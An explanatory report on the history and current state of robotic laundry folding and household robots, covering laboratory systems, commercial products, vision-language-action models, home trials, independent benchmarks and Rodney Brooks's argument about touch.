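In 2010, a robot at the University of California, Berkeley, took about 20 minutes to fold a towel. In 2026, a French company claimed that its robot had folded towels for 18 hours at about two-thirds of a worker's pace. But a laundry robot now on sale in California still needs a remote operator's help with trousers.

### Why cloth is hard

A towel changes shape when a robot lifts it, so even a rough model of it as a 10-by-10 grid of points needs 300 numbers, three coordinates for each point. A mug keeps its shape and needs only six, for its position and orientation. The towel's fabric holds neighbouring points together, which rules out many combinations, but far too many remain for engineers to list. There is also no single correct place to grasp a towel, according to Figure's *Helix Learns to Fold Laundry*.

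The corner a robot needs may also be hidden under two layers of fabric, and a sleeve may be inside the shirt. Moving the cloth to find them changes its shape, so the robot has to work out the new shape and revise its plan after every grasp, as KrASIA's *What, exactly, should count as the “ChatGPT moment” for embodied intelligence?* explains. People shake a shirt out and feel when it slips, usually without thinking about it.

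Jeremy Maitin-Shepard, who led the Berkeley work as a doctoral student, pointed out that standard factory methods could already fold a towel from a known starting position. The harder part was picking a towel out of a heap and getting it into that position.

### The Berkeley towel folder

The Berkeley team used a PR2, a two-armed wheeled robot built by Willow Garage. *Researchers develop a robot that folds towels* (Ness, 2010) describes how the robot dealt with a heap of towels it had not handled before.

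The robot lifted one towel with a gripper and turned it slowly in front of two cameras. The program measured distances by comparing the two images, as Moravec's program had done for the Stanford Cart. It then looked for corners in the resulting three-dimensional shape and ignored colour and pattern, which differ from towel to towel.

The robot then changed its grip and repeated the search until it held two neighbouring corners, one in each gripper. This let it spread the crumpled towel into a rectangle between its arms. It laid the towel on a table, folded it, smoothed it after each fold and added it to a stack.

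The robot succeeded in all 50 trials, with towels of various sizes, colours and materials. With only 50 trials, the true failure rate could have been as high as about 6%, but the method was clearly reliable for towels.

It was also extremely slow. In *Laundry duty getting you down?* (2011), Pieter Abbeel, who supervised the project, said that the program needed two or three seconds to match one pair of images and had to look at the towel from many angles. Finding one corner could take five minutes, and the robot then had to find the second. Michigan Public (2015) puts the total at 20 minutes per towel, so the search for corners took about half the time. The team eventually got this down to a minute and a half, but the robot could still fail on a bundled-up sock or an inside-out baby's onesie.

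### From towels to clothes

The Berkeley group's next method used gravity in place of most of the image matching. In *Bringing Clothing into Desired Configurations with Limited Perception* (Cusumano-Towner, Singh and colleagues, 2011), the PR2 holds a garment up with one gripper, grasps the lowest-hanging point with the other, releases the first grip and repeats the procedure. With a pair of trousers, the lowest point is usually the hem of one leg, and lifting that hem leaves the other hem lowest. After two or three rounds, the robot is probably holding one of only a few places on the garment.

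The program tracked these possibilities as probabilities. If the robot holds point *i*, the chance that point *j* hangs lowest is

P(*j* lowest | *i* held) = exp(λ*d*ᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(λ*d*ᵢₖ)

where *d*ᵢⱼ is how far *j* hangs below *i* in a simple simulation, and λ expresses how closely real cloth follows the simulation. The sum covers every point on the garment. Points that hang low in the simulation therefore get most of the probability, but the others stay possible.

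The program then narrowed the choice further by measuring the garment's height as it hung from one gripper and its outline when the robot held it with both. If the height was 70 cm, for example, the program could practically rule out any position for which the simulation predicted 40 cm. It picked the most likely garment and position and planned the moves needed to hold the garment properly, such as by the shoulders for a T-shirt.

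The team tested the system successfully on seven garments of various types. But the program chose from a set of candidate garments, each represented as a mesh of points. That works for clothes that have already been modelled, but households keep acquiring new ones.

### Laundroid and FoldiMate

Two companies tried to sell folding machines to households in the following years. Laundroid, from the Japanese company Seven Dreamers, was a cabinet about the size of a wardrobe. The owner put clean clothes in a drawer, and the machine lifted out each item, identified it with cameras and took several minutes to fold it. Seven Dreamers went bankrupt in 2019.

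FoldiMate users had to do the hardest step themselves, clipping each garment to the front of the machine. The machine then pulled the garment in and folded it quickly. It was not suitable for socks, underwear or bed sheets. The company closed in 2021.

High prices and repeated delays can make a product fail even if the technology works, so the two failures are an imperfect measure of how hard folding is. But FoldiMate's design fits Maitin-Shepard's point. Once a person has found the shoulders and straightened the shirt, a fairly simple machine can do the rest, though clipping up a shirt may not be much less work than folding it.

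Commercial laundries have found robots more useful for loading folding machines than for folding. They already had the machines, but people had to feed in the towels and sheets. VELUM, a robot from the Munich company Sewts, feeds in 500 to 600 textiles an hour, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *intelligent robots for commercial laundries*. A laundry in Bavaria has used it since November 2022.

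### SpeedFolding

By 2022, a laboratory robot could flatten and fold a crumpled garment in about two minutes. In *SpeedFolding*, Avigal, Berscheid and colleagues (2022) used a robot with two arms above a table and a camera overhead. From an image of the garment, a neural network selected one of several actions and where to grasp. The robot could fling the garment out like a bed sheet, drag it across the table to remove wrinkles, or pick up a corner and move it.

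Once the network classified the garment as smooth enough, the robot folded it along lines a person had drawn on a template. One T-shirt template worked for other T-shirts, but a towel needed its own.

The robot learned to smooth cloth by trial and error, for which it needed a score. The researchers rewarded each action with

*r* = max(tanh[α(*c*′ − *c*) + β(*p*′ − *p*)], 0)

where *c* and *c*′ are the area the garment covers before and after the action, and *p* and *p*′ are the network's confidence, before and after, that it is ready to fold. The constants α and β set the weight of each part. An action that spreads the shirt out or makes it smoother earns a positive reward, and an action that makes things worse earns nothing.

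The second part of the score matters because a shirt can cover nearly all the area it should and still have wrinkles that spoil the fold. The score measures only the smoothing. Three people judged the finished folds by majority vote.

To train the robot, people first spent an hour marking good actions in 600 images. The robot then tried 2,200 actions by itself over 16 hours, and people spent three more hours relabelling 1,500 examples of less common situations. All the training used a single T-shirt.

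On that T-shirt, the robot succeeded 93% of the time and averaged 109 seconds. Avigal and colleagues estimate that earlier systems managed three to six folds an hour, compared with 30 to 40 for SpeedFolding. The fastest version combined the last fling with the first fold and took 82 seconds, but it needed to know the shirt's dimensions. The researchers also tried the "two-second" T-shirt fold that people learn from online guides. It worked only 53% of the time, partly because the grippers often failed to grasp the cloth from above.

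Each figure comes from only 15 trials, so 93% means 14 successes, and the true rate could plausibly be as low as 70%. The figures also exclude trials that ended early because the software could not plan a movement. That is reasonable in a study of folding, but a customer would count those trials as failures.

Performance fell slightly on unfamiliar items. The robot took 141 seconds to fold a T-shirt of a different colour and stiffness, with 12 successes out of 15. A towel took only 59 seconds, with 13 successes, but the network did not recognise at first when the towel was flat, so the team had to add 20 pictures of smooth towels and retrain it. With so few trials, the differences in success rate could easily be chance. The need to retrain for a plain rectangle of cloth is clearer evidence that the skill was narrow.

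Better software alone might not have been enough for other robots of the time. In *Learning to Fold Real Garments with One Arm* (2022), a person remotely controlling a one-armed robot averaged only 76% on a measure of how well the folded garment matched the target shape. Small errors often meant flattening the garment again. The person presumably knew how to fold a shirt, so much of the difficulty came from working with one gripper that could only pick cloth up and put it down.

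### Towels for 18 hours

Gobano Robotics, a Nantes company, installed a folding robot at a Henri Wartner Group laundry in summer 2026, according to HuffPost Greece's *Γαλλικό ρομπότ διπλώνει πετσέτες 18 ώρες χωρίς ανθρώπινη βοήθεια*. The robot has two arms on a fixed base, and during the reported shift it folded only white towels. Gobano claims that it worked for 18 hours with a 99.5% success rate, at 68% of a human worker's speed. At that rate, it would fold as many towels in 18 hours as a person would in a little over 12.

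According to Popular Science, the company first trained it on human demonstrations of towel folding. The control software then practised in simulation by reinforcement learning before moving to the real robot, whose work provides data for further training. Simulation is evidently useful for cloth too, at least when the cloth is all of one kind.

The robot also checks its own work. If a towel is too difficult, the robot puts it back on the heap and tries again later. This may account for much of its reliability, since retries help with whole towels just as they do with the single steps of a chore. One retry after each failure would raise SpeedFolding's 93% to 1 − 0.07² = 99.5%, the same as Gobano's figure, though this doesn't show that Gobano's robot fails on 7% of its first attempts. It is also unclear from the reported figure whether a towel put back on the heap counts as a failure.

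Dyna Robotics, a Californian company, had already made a similar claim for its DYNA-1 system. The European's *Robot folds 800 napkins in 24 hours* reports more than 800 napkins in a day, a 99.4% success rate and 60% of human throughput. These numbers imply about 108 seconds per napkin for the robot and 65 seconds for a person. Sixty-five seconds is a long time to fold a napkin, so either the fold was elaborate or the human benchmark was slow. Gobano's 68% is similarly hard to interpret without the number of towels the worker folded. Dyna's robots are still in commercial use, running for up to 16 hours a day in hotels and laundries, according to heise online.

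### Clothes at home

Household machines have to handle much more variety, and they perform worse. Isaac 0, from the San Francisco company Weave Robotics, costs about $8,000 and stands on a fixed base beside a table. It folds a load in 30 to 90 minutes. One dry-cleaning company estimates that a person needs about 20 minutes for an average load, according to Michigan Public (2022).

Isaac 0 can fold T-shirts, shorts and long-sleeved tops by itself. New Atlas' *This robot can fold your laundry* reports that a remote operator has to help with trousers, underwear and pillowcases, often by taking over for five to ten seconds. The time per load therefore includes the operator's work as well as the robot's. KTVU's *San Francisco tech company debuts laundry-folding robot* reports that the robot cannot fold large blankets or bed sheets at all.

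In January 2026, LG demonstrated CLOiD, a home robot that folded a towel in 30 seconds. That is faster than SpeedFolding, but an assistant had already laid the towel out in front of the robot. Popular Science reports that CLOiD could not take the towel from a hamper, so the demonstration left out the step that took the Berkeley robot ten minutes.

SeeLight S1 is a humanoid robot intended for general housework. Its maker, GigaAI, announced a free trial in 100 Chinese households in June 2026 (Chen and Liu, 2026, *Robot housekeepers in China set to enter homes in trial*). eWeek's *China’s GigaAI Sends 100 Humanoid Robots Into Homes for Real-World Chore Trial* cites accounts in Global Times that the robot can take more than ten minutes to fold a single piece of clothing, which is roughly the speed of laboratory systems from the early 2010s. But the report is second-hand and gives neither the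 type of garment nor a success rate, so it is weak evidence of the robot's average performance.

| System | Items | Time per item | Success rate | Setting | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley PR2 (2010) | Unfamiliar towels | About 20 min | 50 of 50 | Laboratory | Developers |
| SpeedFolding (2022) | T-shirt used in training | 109 s | 14 of 15 | Laboratory | Developers |
| SpeedFolding (2022) | Unfamiliar T-shirt | 141 s | 12 of 15 | Laboratory | Developers |
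| DYNA-1 (2025) | Napkins | About 108 s | 99.4% | Company test | Company |
| Isaac 0 (2026) | Mixed clothing, with remote help | 30–90 min per load | Not given | Homes | Company |
| Gobano (2026) | White towels | 68% of a worker's throughput | 99.5% | Industrial laundry | Company |
| SeeLight S1 (2026) | One garment, type not given | Over 10 min | Not given | Household use | Press reports |

The success rates are not directly comparable because the PR2 had to fold towels it had never handled, while Gobano's robot folds the same type all day. For towels alone, reliability was already excellent in 2010, and most of the improvement since has been in speed.

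Developers or their companies measured every success rate in the table. Outside tests are less favorable. *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared general-purpose robot models at 124 sites, including homes and factories, and found that all of them struggled to complete open-ended tasks reliably. Another part of the study gave each model 100 demonstrations per task, including tasks that involved handling towels and clothes. The models' rankings on different types of robot agreed only weakly, with a score of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each type of robot had its own set of tasks, which probably explains some of the disagreement, but a good result on one robot is not enough to predict results on another.

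### How 99.5% can coexist with poor results on clothes

A success rate describes a robot together with the items it received. If a basket contains several types of item, the overall rate is

*P* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + …

where *w* is each type's share of the basket and *p* is the robot's success rate on it. Gobano's test had a single type, white towels, with a share of 1. Suppose the same robot folded a basket that was half towels and half clothes, and succeeded with 70% of the clothes. Its overall rate would be about 85%. In a 30-item basket, it would spoil four or five items on average, and the owner would have to check the whole pile to find them.

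Towels are also easier to fold than most laundry. A plain towel has four similar corners and often looks the same on both sides, so many different grasps lead to the same fold. A shirt has a front and a back, a collar and two sleeves, and it may be inside out. To turn it right side out, the robot has to reach inside, which is a different skill from folding.

Weight and colour matter too. *SpeedFolding* assumed the garment would stand out clearly from the table, and its developers warned that patterned fabric could be harder to classify. *A Data-Centric Approach For Dual-Arm Robotic Garment Flattening* (2022) found that jeans sometimes slipped out of a robot's grippers because they were heavier than other clothes. The robot took more than three minutes to spread out an item, before any folding.

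Retrying is much less useful with mixed clothing. A second attempt helps when the first failed through bad luck, such as a towel landing awkwardly. But if the robot has no workable method for an inside-out sock, it will fail again after putting the sock back on the heap. If 7% of a family's clothes are of kinds the robot cannot fold, it can fold at most 93% of them, however often it retries.

This difference matters less to a laundry than to a family, because a hotel laundry can send all its white towels to one machine. In *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain (2026) point out that long working hours make up for a robot's slowness. They consider laundry folding one of the two household tasks closest to practical use, and suggest that a home robot could be five times slower than a person and still be worthwhile if it worked while the owner was out. They are mainly concerned about whether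 household robots can cope with new objects and arrangements.

Folding is also only part of doing laundry. Wai-keung Fung, a roboticist at Cardiff Metropolitan University, writes in The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026) that no robot can yet reliably carry the basket, sort the clothes, load and empty the machine, hang things up, iron and fold.

### What researchers expected

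In 2016, the research group AI Impacts and its collaborators asked machine-learning researchers when each of 32 milestones would become feasible. One was to "fold laundry as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee". *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the answers of 352 researchers, each of whom saw only some of the questions. The median forecast for this milestone was between five and six years, or about 2022.

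A separate 2019 survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), was less optimistic. The median respondent gave folding laundry a 55% chance of being achieved within ten years, which puts the date for a 50% chance shortly before 2029. Only 16 people answered this question. A quarter of them gave a chance of 27% or less, and another quarter gave 90% or more.

AI Impacts kept its questions nearly identical when it surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023, according to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). In its summary of the results, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gives examples of milestones that respondents gave at least an even chance of arriving by 2028. The examples include building a payment website and composing a convincing imitation of a pop song, but no physical task.

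No published result meets the laundry milestone. Gobano's robot is probably reliable enough, but it is slower than a laundry worker and folds only towels. Isaac 0 handles more kinds of clothing but needs human help and more time. Someone could still argue that the milestone is feasible, because the survey counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year. A store employee also mostly folds clean, dry clothes of a few types, which is easier than folding a family's washing. That argument is hard to test until a laboratory tries, and the 2022 date has passed either way.

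The same surveys covered the Putnam competition, a difficult mathematics contest for university students in the United States and Canada. The 2016 milestone was to match the best human entrants. In 2019, the median respondent gave AI a 5% chance of performing well in the Putnam within ten years and a 50% chance within fifty. In November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 problems, on which the best human score was 90. The problems had been public for almost a year, and DeepSeek gave the model a lot of computing time. Even so, this score and the research-level results of 2026 leave little doubt that AI has reached the milestone.

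Almost thirty years after Moravec published his paradox, researchers therefore expected a robot to fold laundry long before a program could match the best Putnam entrants, and got the order wrong. The missed laundry date does not by itself show that experts are too optimistic about AI, because their Putnam forecast was too pessimistic by decades.

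## Household robots in homes they have not seen

A household robot has to cope with whatever furniture, toys and bedding a family owns, whereas a laundry can give its robot only white towels. The household robot must therefore apply what it learned in some homes to homes it has not seen. Most developers now try to do this with a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements.

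### How a vision-language-action model works

Training usually starts with a network that has already learned from pictures and text on the web. This network can describe a photograph and locate the objects in it, so it can probably recognise a drying rack in a kitchen no robot has entered. It splits each image into small patches and processes them in one sequence with the words of the instruction.

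The developers then need examples of movement, which they often get by teleoperation, where a person controls the robot remotely. A computer records the camera images, joint positions and operator's commands. The recording shows exactly which command followed each image, but every hour of recording requires an operator and a robot for an hour.

Video of people doing housework is far cheaper than robot data, but it contains no robot commands, and a gripper cannot copy everything a hand does. Skills that don't depend on the hands transfer more easily from people to robots. Figure's *Project Go-Big* describes a humanoid that learned to navigate from human video alone. Its network only had to output a direction and a speed, which mean much the same for a person and a robot.

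The network learns from teleoperated demonstrations by imitation. Training adjusts it to increase the average of

log π(*a*ₜ:ₜ₊ₕ | *o*ₜ, ℓ)

where *o*ₜ stands for the camera images and joint positions at time *t*, ℓ is the instruction, *a*ₜ:ₜ₊ₕ is the series of commands the demonstrator gave next, and π is the probability the network assigns to that series. In other words, the network learns to make the demonstrator's next movements likely, given the same view and the same instruction.

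Predicting a short series of commands, called a chunk, makes the robot's movements smoother and gives the network time to calculate the next chunk. At 50 commands a second, a chunk of 50 covers one second. But the robot may finish a movement that no longer makes sense, for example because a towel slipped halfway through.

Once trained, the model runs in a loop in which the cameras take images, the network predicts a chunk, and the robot carries out some or all of it. If the towel has slipped, the next images show where it is now, and the next chunk can start from there. This works only if training included something similar. A skilled demonstrator rarely drops things, so a robot that has drifted slightly off course may face a scene unlike any of its examples, and its errors then compound.

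### π0.5 in unfamiliar kitchens and bedrooms

Physical Intelligence tested this approach in new homes in 2025 with π0.5. The model ran on wheeled robots with four cameras and two arms, each ending in a simple two-fingered gripper. Given a command such as "put away the dishes", the network first generates a smaller instruction, such as "pick up the plate", and then predicts movements to carry it out. Physical Intelligence expresses this as

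π(*a*, *s* | *o*, ℓ) = π(*a* | *o*, *s*) × π(*s* | *o*, ℓ)

where *s* is the smaller instruction. The movements depend on the overall command only through *s*, so if the network chooses the wrong step, the robot may carry it out perfectly and still fail.

This division lets each part learn from different data. People labelled the steps in recorded tasks, and web data helped the network interpret a scene. Expert users also coached the robot in words, one small instruction at a time, and these sessions became training examples. Movement data could come from other robots, including ones fixed in place.

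To generate a movement, π0.5 uses a method called flow matching. In training, the computer mixes a demonstrated chunk *a* with random noise ω in varying proportions:

mixture = τ*a* + (1 − τ)ω

where τ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the demonstrated movement). The network sees the mixture, the images and the small instruction, and learns to predict the difference ω − *a*. When the robot is working, the network starts from pure noise and removes a tenth of the predicted difference ten times, which leaves a usable movement. This suits tasks with several good solutions. If half the demonstrators reached around a jug on the left and half on the right, the average of their movements would knock it over, whereas starting from noise lets the network settle on one side.

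The developers recorded about 400 hours of their mobile robots doing housework in about 100 homes. This is a tiny amount of data compared with the text used to train a language model, and it made up only 2.4% of the examples in the first phase of training. The rest came from sources including robot arms fixed to surfaces in a wider range of homes, laboratory robots and the web.

The most realistic test took place in three homes that had contributed no training data. The robots put dishes in a sink, items in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket. Most tasks lasted two to five minutes, and each task's score was averaged over ten trials. Physical Intelligence reports consistent success, but its scoring gave partial credit, so a robot that put half the dishes in the sink scored about 50%.

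In a second experiment, the team trained versions of the model on mobile-robot data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations, keeping the number of distinct examples equal, and tested them in mock homes. Performance generally improved with more locations. The version trained on 104 locations did about as well as one trained in the test homes themselves. On these four tasks, then, an unfamiliar home was no longer much of a handicap, and most of the remaining failures would probably have occurred in a familiar home too.

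Data from the 104 locations alone was not enough. Without the other training data, performance was significantly worse, even for a version trained in the test homes. Removing the data from either group of other robots also caused a clear drop, evidently because experience with other grippers helps a robot pick things up. Removing the web data made no significant difference to how well the robot did the chores, but it made the robot worse at picking out kinds of objects that were missing from its robot training.

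Physical Intelligence's later model, π\*0.6, learns from practice as well as imitation. The robot attempts a task, a person corrects some of its mistakes by teleoperation, and a second network learns to estimate how well each attempt is going, so that training can favour the better actions. This practice addresses the shortage of examples in which something has already gone wrong. The company reports that it more than doubled the work done per hour on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved the failure rate.

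Human video has also become more useful, especially for models that have already trained on a wide variety of tasks, scenes and robots. These models can learn things from it that were absent from their robot data, such as how to tidy a home they have not seen. Figure relies on human video much more heavily.

### Helix 2.5 in thirty homes

Figure's previous system, Helix 02, could unload a dishwasher only after training on data from the places where it would work. Its successor, Helix 2.5, which Figure presented on 17 September 2026, produced the 56% result mentioned at the start of this report. Figure rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area for the trials, according to *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, a report by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

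Figure calls the test zero-shot, meaning that the robot had no training specific to the setting. The robot had trained on all three chores elsewhere, so only the homes and objects were new to it. The trials therefore tested whether a known skill carries over to a new place. They did not cover other chores, such as watering the plants.

Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas* (2026) gives the rules, which Figure fixed before the trials.

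| Chore | What counted as success | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Tidying a living room | All 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket | 1 minute per toy |
| Folding towels | Each towel folded with its four corners within an inch of each other | 3 minutes per towel |
| Making a bed | Pillows and both corners of the duvet in the top third of the bed, fabric smooth | 1 minute per pillow and per side of the duvet |

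The robot got no credit for a partly finished chore, and any safety intervention by a person counted as a failure. Figure used one fixed version of the network for each chore in all 30 homes. An AI model and then human reviewers checked that none of the toys, towels or bedding had appeared in the training data for the chores.

In *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*, an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, Леви reports that the robot completed 237 of 420 attempts. It made an average of 14 attempts per home. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate would likely be between about 52% and 61%. The real uncertainty is larger because attempts in the same home share its lighting and furniture. The overall rate also combines three chores of different difficulty, so it is a poor measure of how well the robot makes beds.

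### What human video added

Most of the training behind Helix 2.5 used Index, Figure's collection of videos of people doing everyday activities. Contributors film themselves with a phone app or wearable cameras. Figure's *Introducing Index* reports over 16 million uploaded videos and more than 44,000 weekly active users. According to Леви, Index had passed 86,000 weekly active users by September and was growing by about 35 minutes of video every second. At that rate, it gains as many hours in 12 minutes as Physical Intelligence had recorded with its mobile robots for π0.5. However, an hour of human video contains no robot commands and is less useful for training a robot.

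To measure the effect of Index, Figure trained two networks on identical data for the three chores. One started from random values and the other from the network already trained on Index. Figure used the same architecture, training method, training settings and evaluation for both, and the judges did not know which network was in control. The network with Index succeeded 56% of the time, and the one without it 9% (Леви gives 8.3%).

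This comparison is well designed, and a difference that large is very unlikely to be chance. However, it measures the benefit of Index only against no earlier training. Most vision-language-action models, including Helix 02, start from a network trained on web images and text, but Helix 2.5 trained on Index from random values. The 9% is therefore a low baseline, and competing systems might score higher. Testing a third network that started from web data would have shown whether human video is better than the usual starting point.

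Scoring only complete chores also magnifies the gain. Suppose a robot has 14 toys to put away and an equal, independent chance of success with each. To finish the chore 56% of the time, it would have to handle each toy correctly about 96% of the time, because 0.96¹⁴ is about 0.56. To finish 9% of the time, it would need a success rate of about 84% per toy. On this rough model, Index reduced failures per toy from 16% to 4%, which is a large improvement but less striking than the sixfold rise in completed chores.

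The same arithmetic shows why π0.5 and Helix 2.5 are hard to compare. A robot that put away 96% of the toys would score about 96% with Physical Intelligence's partial credit but 56% under Figure's rule. The partial score probably better reflects how useful the robot was to an owner who comes home to one toy on the floor. But even 56% overstates its usefulness to an owner who wants all three chores done without checking, since a robot with that success rate on each chore would complete all three only 18% of the time.

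Figure designed, ran and scored the trials itself, and Gulf News notes that no outside researchers have reviewed the results. Figure also cautions that general humanoid robotics remains unsolved, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*.

### Tests that developers do not control

Three shared tests from 2025 offer a check on such claims, though none reproduces Figure's trials. In the BEHAVIOR challenge, run by a Stanford-based group, teams competed on 50 simulated household chores, such as picking up rubbish and putting away Halloween decorations. The organisers supplied 200 teleoperated demonstrations of each chore, 10,000 in all. A simulated robot had to do the same chores with the objects in different positions, and received partial credit for each part of the goal it achieved.

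The winning entry scored 26%. Its developers had adapted π0.5, so a weak starting model cannot be the only reason for the low score. Many of the chores were longer than those in Physical Intelligence's home trials and required the robot to remember what it had already done. Simulation may also have made some chores harder, because software only approximates the contact between a gripper and an object. Still, success at putting dishes in a sink does not seem to carry over easily to a list of 50 chores.

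RoboArena uses real robots and lets outsiders choose the tasks. Researchers at seven universities set up the same type of robot arm, invented their own tasks and ran two models on each without knowing which was which. They then recorded which one did better. The first round included more than 600 such comparisons among seven models. Software turned the results into a ranking, similar to the way chess ratings work. In the simplest version of this method, the chance that model *i* beats model *j* is

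1 / (1 + exp(θⱼ − θᵢ))

where θ is each model's rating. The method makes it difficult for a developer to choose flattering tasks. It has the limitation that ratings are relative, so the best model in the ranking may still fail at most of what people ask it to do. The arms also stood on tables, which left out walking and navigation.

The best independent evidence from 2026 is still RoboColosseum's finding that every model struggled with open-ended tasks. Figure's 56% success rate on three familiar chores is consistent with that finding, since a robot would presumably do worse at chores nobody had prepared it for.

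Butter-Bench tests planning separately from dexterity. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems in real workplaces, gave language models control of a robot vacuum cleaner with no arms and asked them to deliver butter in an office. The model issued commands such as where to drive, looked at camera pictures and exchanged messages with people. Its tasks included finding the package likely to contain butter, noticing that the person who had asked for it had moved, and waiting for confirmation that the person had picked it up.

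The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40% of the tasks on average. People controlling the same robot averaged 95%, so the hardware can't explain the gap. The people lost points mostly because they did not always wait for the confirmation. A version of Gemini that Google trained specifically for robotics did worse than the general one.

These scores date from October 2025. In the following year, the best scores on unfamiliar puzzle environments such as ARC-AGI-3 rose from almost nothing to well over half, so newer models would probably do much better at delivering butter. The benchmark is better evidence of what household robots need than of the limits of current models. To be useful, even a robot that can grasp any object must also notice when nobody is in the room to take the butter.

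### NEO and its remote helpers

Companies that sell household robots deal with these weaknesses by keeping people involved. 1X, a California robotics company, takes orders for a humanoid called NEO at $20,000, or $499 a month by subscription. It promised the first American deliveries for 2026 and plans to expand to other countries from 2027. Market Business News notes that these company plans do not show that many households have the robot.

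1X describes NEO as arriving with "basic autonomy". Owners can book a session in which a remote expert supervises the robot through a task that is unfamiliar or too complicated for it, and 1X can use the experience to improve the robot. In this description, 1X does not say what share of an ordinary week's housework NEO would do alone.

The arrangement also affects privacy, since someone at the company may see inside the owner's home while the robot works. Buyers would need to know when an operator connects and what happens to the recordings.

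### A robot cleaner for $30 an hour

Tau Robotics, a San Francisco start-up, sells cleaning visits by a humanoid robot instead of selling the robot itself. The Reuters report *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (Frandino, 2026) describes the service as a bet that humanoids can succeed in cluttered homes where automation previously struggled. The robot is 1.32 metres tall, weighs about 35 kilograms and wears rubber soles and Pilates socks for grip.

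The service opened to the public in the summer of 2026 at $30 for an hour's visit. A human cleaner in San Francisco charges about $85 an hour on average, according to Newsit's *Ρομπότ στο Σαν Φρανσίσκο κάνει σκούπισμα, σφουγγάρισμα και το σπίτι «λαμπίκο»*. The lower price is poor evidence of automation, because in August one trained operator controlled the robot throughout each visit, watching live video from its head and wrists. Tau's chief executive, Alex Koch, said in KTVU's *Robot house cleaning service is being offered in this Bay Area city* that each robot is "jointly controlled by a human operator and AI". Each visit therefore still required at least an hour of human work, plus the cost of the robot.

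In return for the low price, the company records every visit and uses the video, including people's unblurred faces, to train the models that it hopes will replace the operators. Customers cannot opt out of the recording. The visits give the company teleoperated demonstrations, which developers find expensive to collect.

How much the robot does alone depends on the chore. Cornelia Weinzierl, a co-founder of Tau, told MIT Technology Review that the robot can vacuum and mop without human help, according to a summary in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). A remote operator must help it load the dishwasher, change sheets, clean the toilet and scrub the bath. For many chores, including making beds and folding laundry, a person performs the movements while wearing sensors, and the robot copies them.

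Small wheeled robots have vacuumed and mopped ordinary homes for years. A humanoid has the advantage that it can climb stairs and move a chair out of the way, but cleaning floors is less of an advance than it might seem if it is the only chore the robot does autonomously. Epoch AI's assessment of what autonomous robots can do excludes robots that follow teleoperated routines, so most of the chores on Tau's list would not yet count.

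The visits also show that human control does not guarantee a clean home. When a reporter from MIT Technology Review booked the service, the robot had trouble with the front stairs, stalled repeatedly and left before the hour was over. Weinzierl blamed heat, which had shut down the remote operator's equipment. On a second visit the robot did better, but it left taps dripping and knocked things over. Another customer found that it wiped a surface fairly well but cleaned the bath less effectively.

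By November 2026, Tau had completed a couple of hundred cleanings and charged $60 for a weekly visit by two robots or $100 for a single visit. CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* reports that Koch expects to phase out the remote operators around 2028 or 2029. The robots would then have to do the chores they now need human help with on their own.

### Brooks's argument about touch

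Better software alone might not prevent the dripping taps. An operator who works from video can see a tap but probably feels little of the resistance as it turns. In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Rodney Brooks argued that the whole field was similarly leaving out touch. Companies were collecting enormous amounts of video in the hope that a neural network could learn from it to control robot hands, but video doesn't record what people feel as they handle objects.

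Brooks begins with how much people rely on touch. The skin of a human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light contact, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. He describes an experiment in which a person picks up a match and lights it, first normally and then with numbed fingertips. The second attempt takes several times as long and the person fumbles repeatedly, despite still being able to see the match and move every finger.

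Brooks also challenges companies' argument that large networks should be able to learn dexterity from huge amounts of data, as they learned speech, images and text. He replies that each of these successes depended on decades of earlier work on capturing and representing the right data. Speech recognition, for example, benefited from telephone engineers' research into which parts of a sound people need to hear. No comparable tradition exists for recording touch. He concludes that networks trained mainly on video will not become dexterous, however much video companies collect.

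The shortage of touch data is probably a stronger reason to take Brooks's conclusion seriously than his point about representation. Researchers have repeatedly replaced hand-designed processing of images and sound with networks that learn more of it themselves, given enough data. The same could happen with touch, but only if somebody collects enough touch data, and a phone camera cannot record touch.

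The results from unfamiliar homes count against the broadest version of his claim, that robots can learn little of practical use from vision. π0.5 put dishes in sinks and made beds without any signal from touch sensors, using camera images and the positions of the robot's joints, grippers and base. Index, which consists of human video, raised Figure's success rate from 9% to 56%.

These chores demand little dexterity, though. A toy can land anywhere in the basket, a duvet corner only has to reach the top third of the bed, and a towel's corners can be an inch apart. The robot can see nearly everything it needs to, and it can often try again after a bad grasp. Buttoning a shirt or finding a key at the bottom of a bag takes more dexterity, because the fingers hide the object and a small error in force makes it slip. The home trials included nothing like these tasks, so they leave Brooks's main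 claim largely untested.

Figure's own engineering suggests that he is right about the importance of touch. Its current robot, Figure 03, has fingertip sensors that detect forces as small as three grams, according to The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty*. It also has cameras in its palms for when the hand blocks the head camera's view. In demonstrations with Helix 02, the robot unscrewed a bottle cap, took a single pill from a medicine box and pushed 5 ml from a syringe. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* credits the touch sensors and palm cameras with making such tasks possible. The company calls these results early, and the demonstrations don't show how often the robot fails.

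The touch sensors also make the 56% harder to interpret. The trials used Figure 03, and Helix 02 had already connected the robot's touch sensors directly to joint control. If Helix 2.5 also used them, its success in the 30 homes did not come from vision alone. Repeating the trials with the touch signals switched off would show whether touch contributed.

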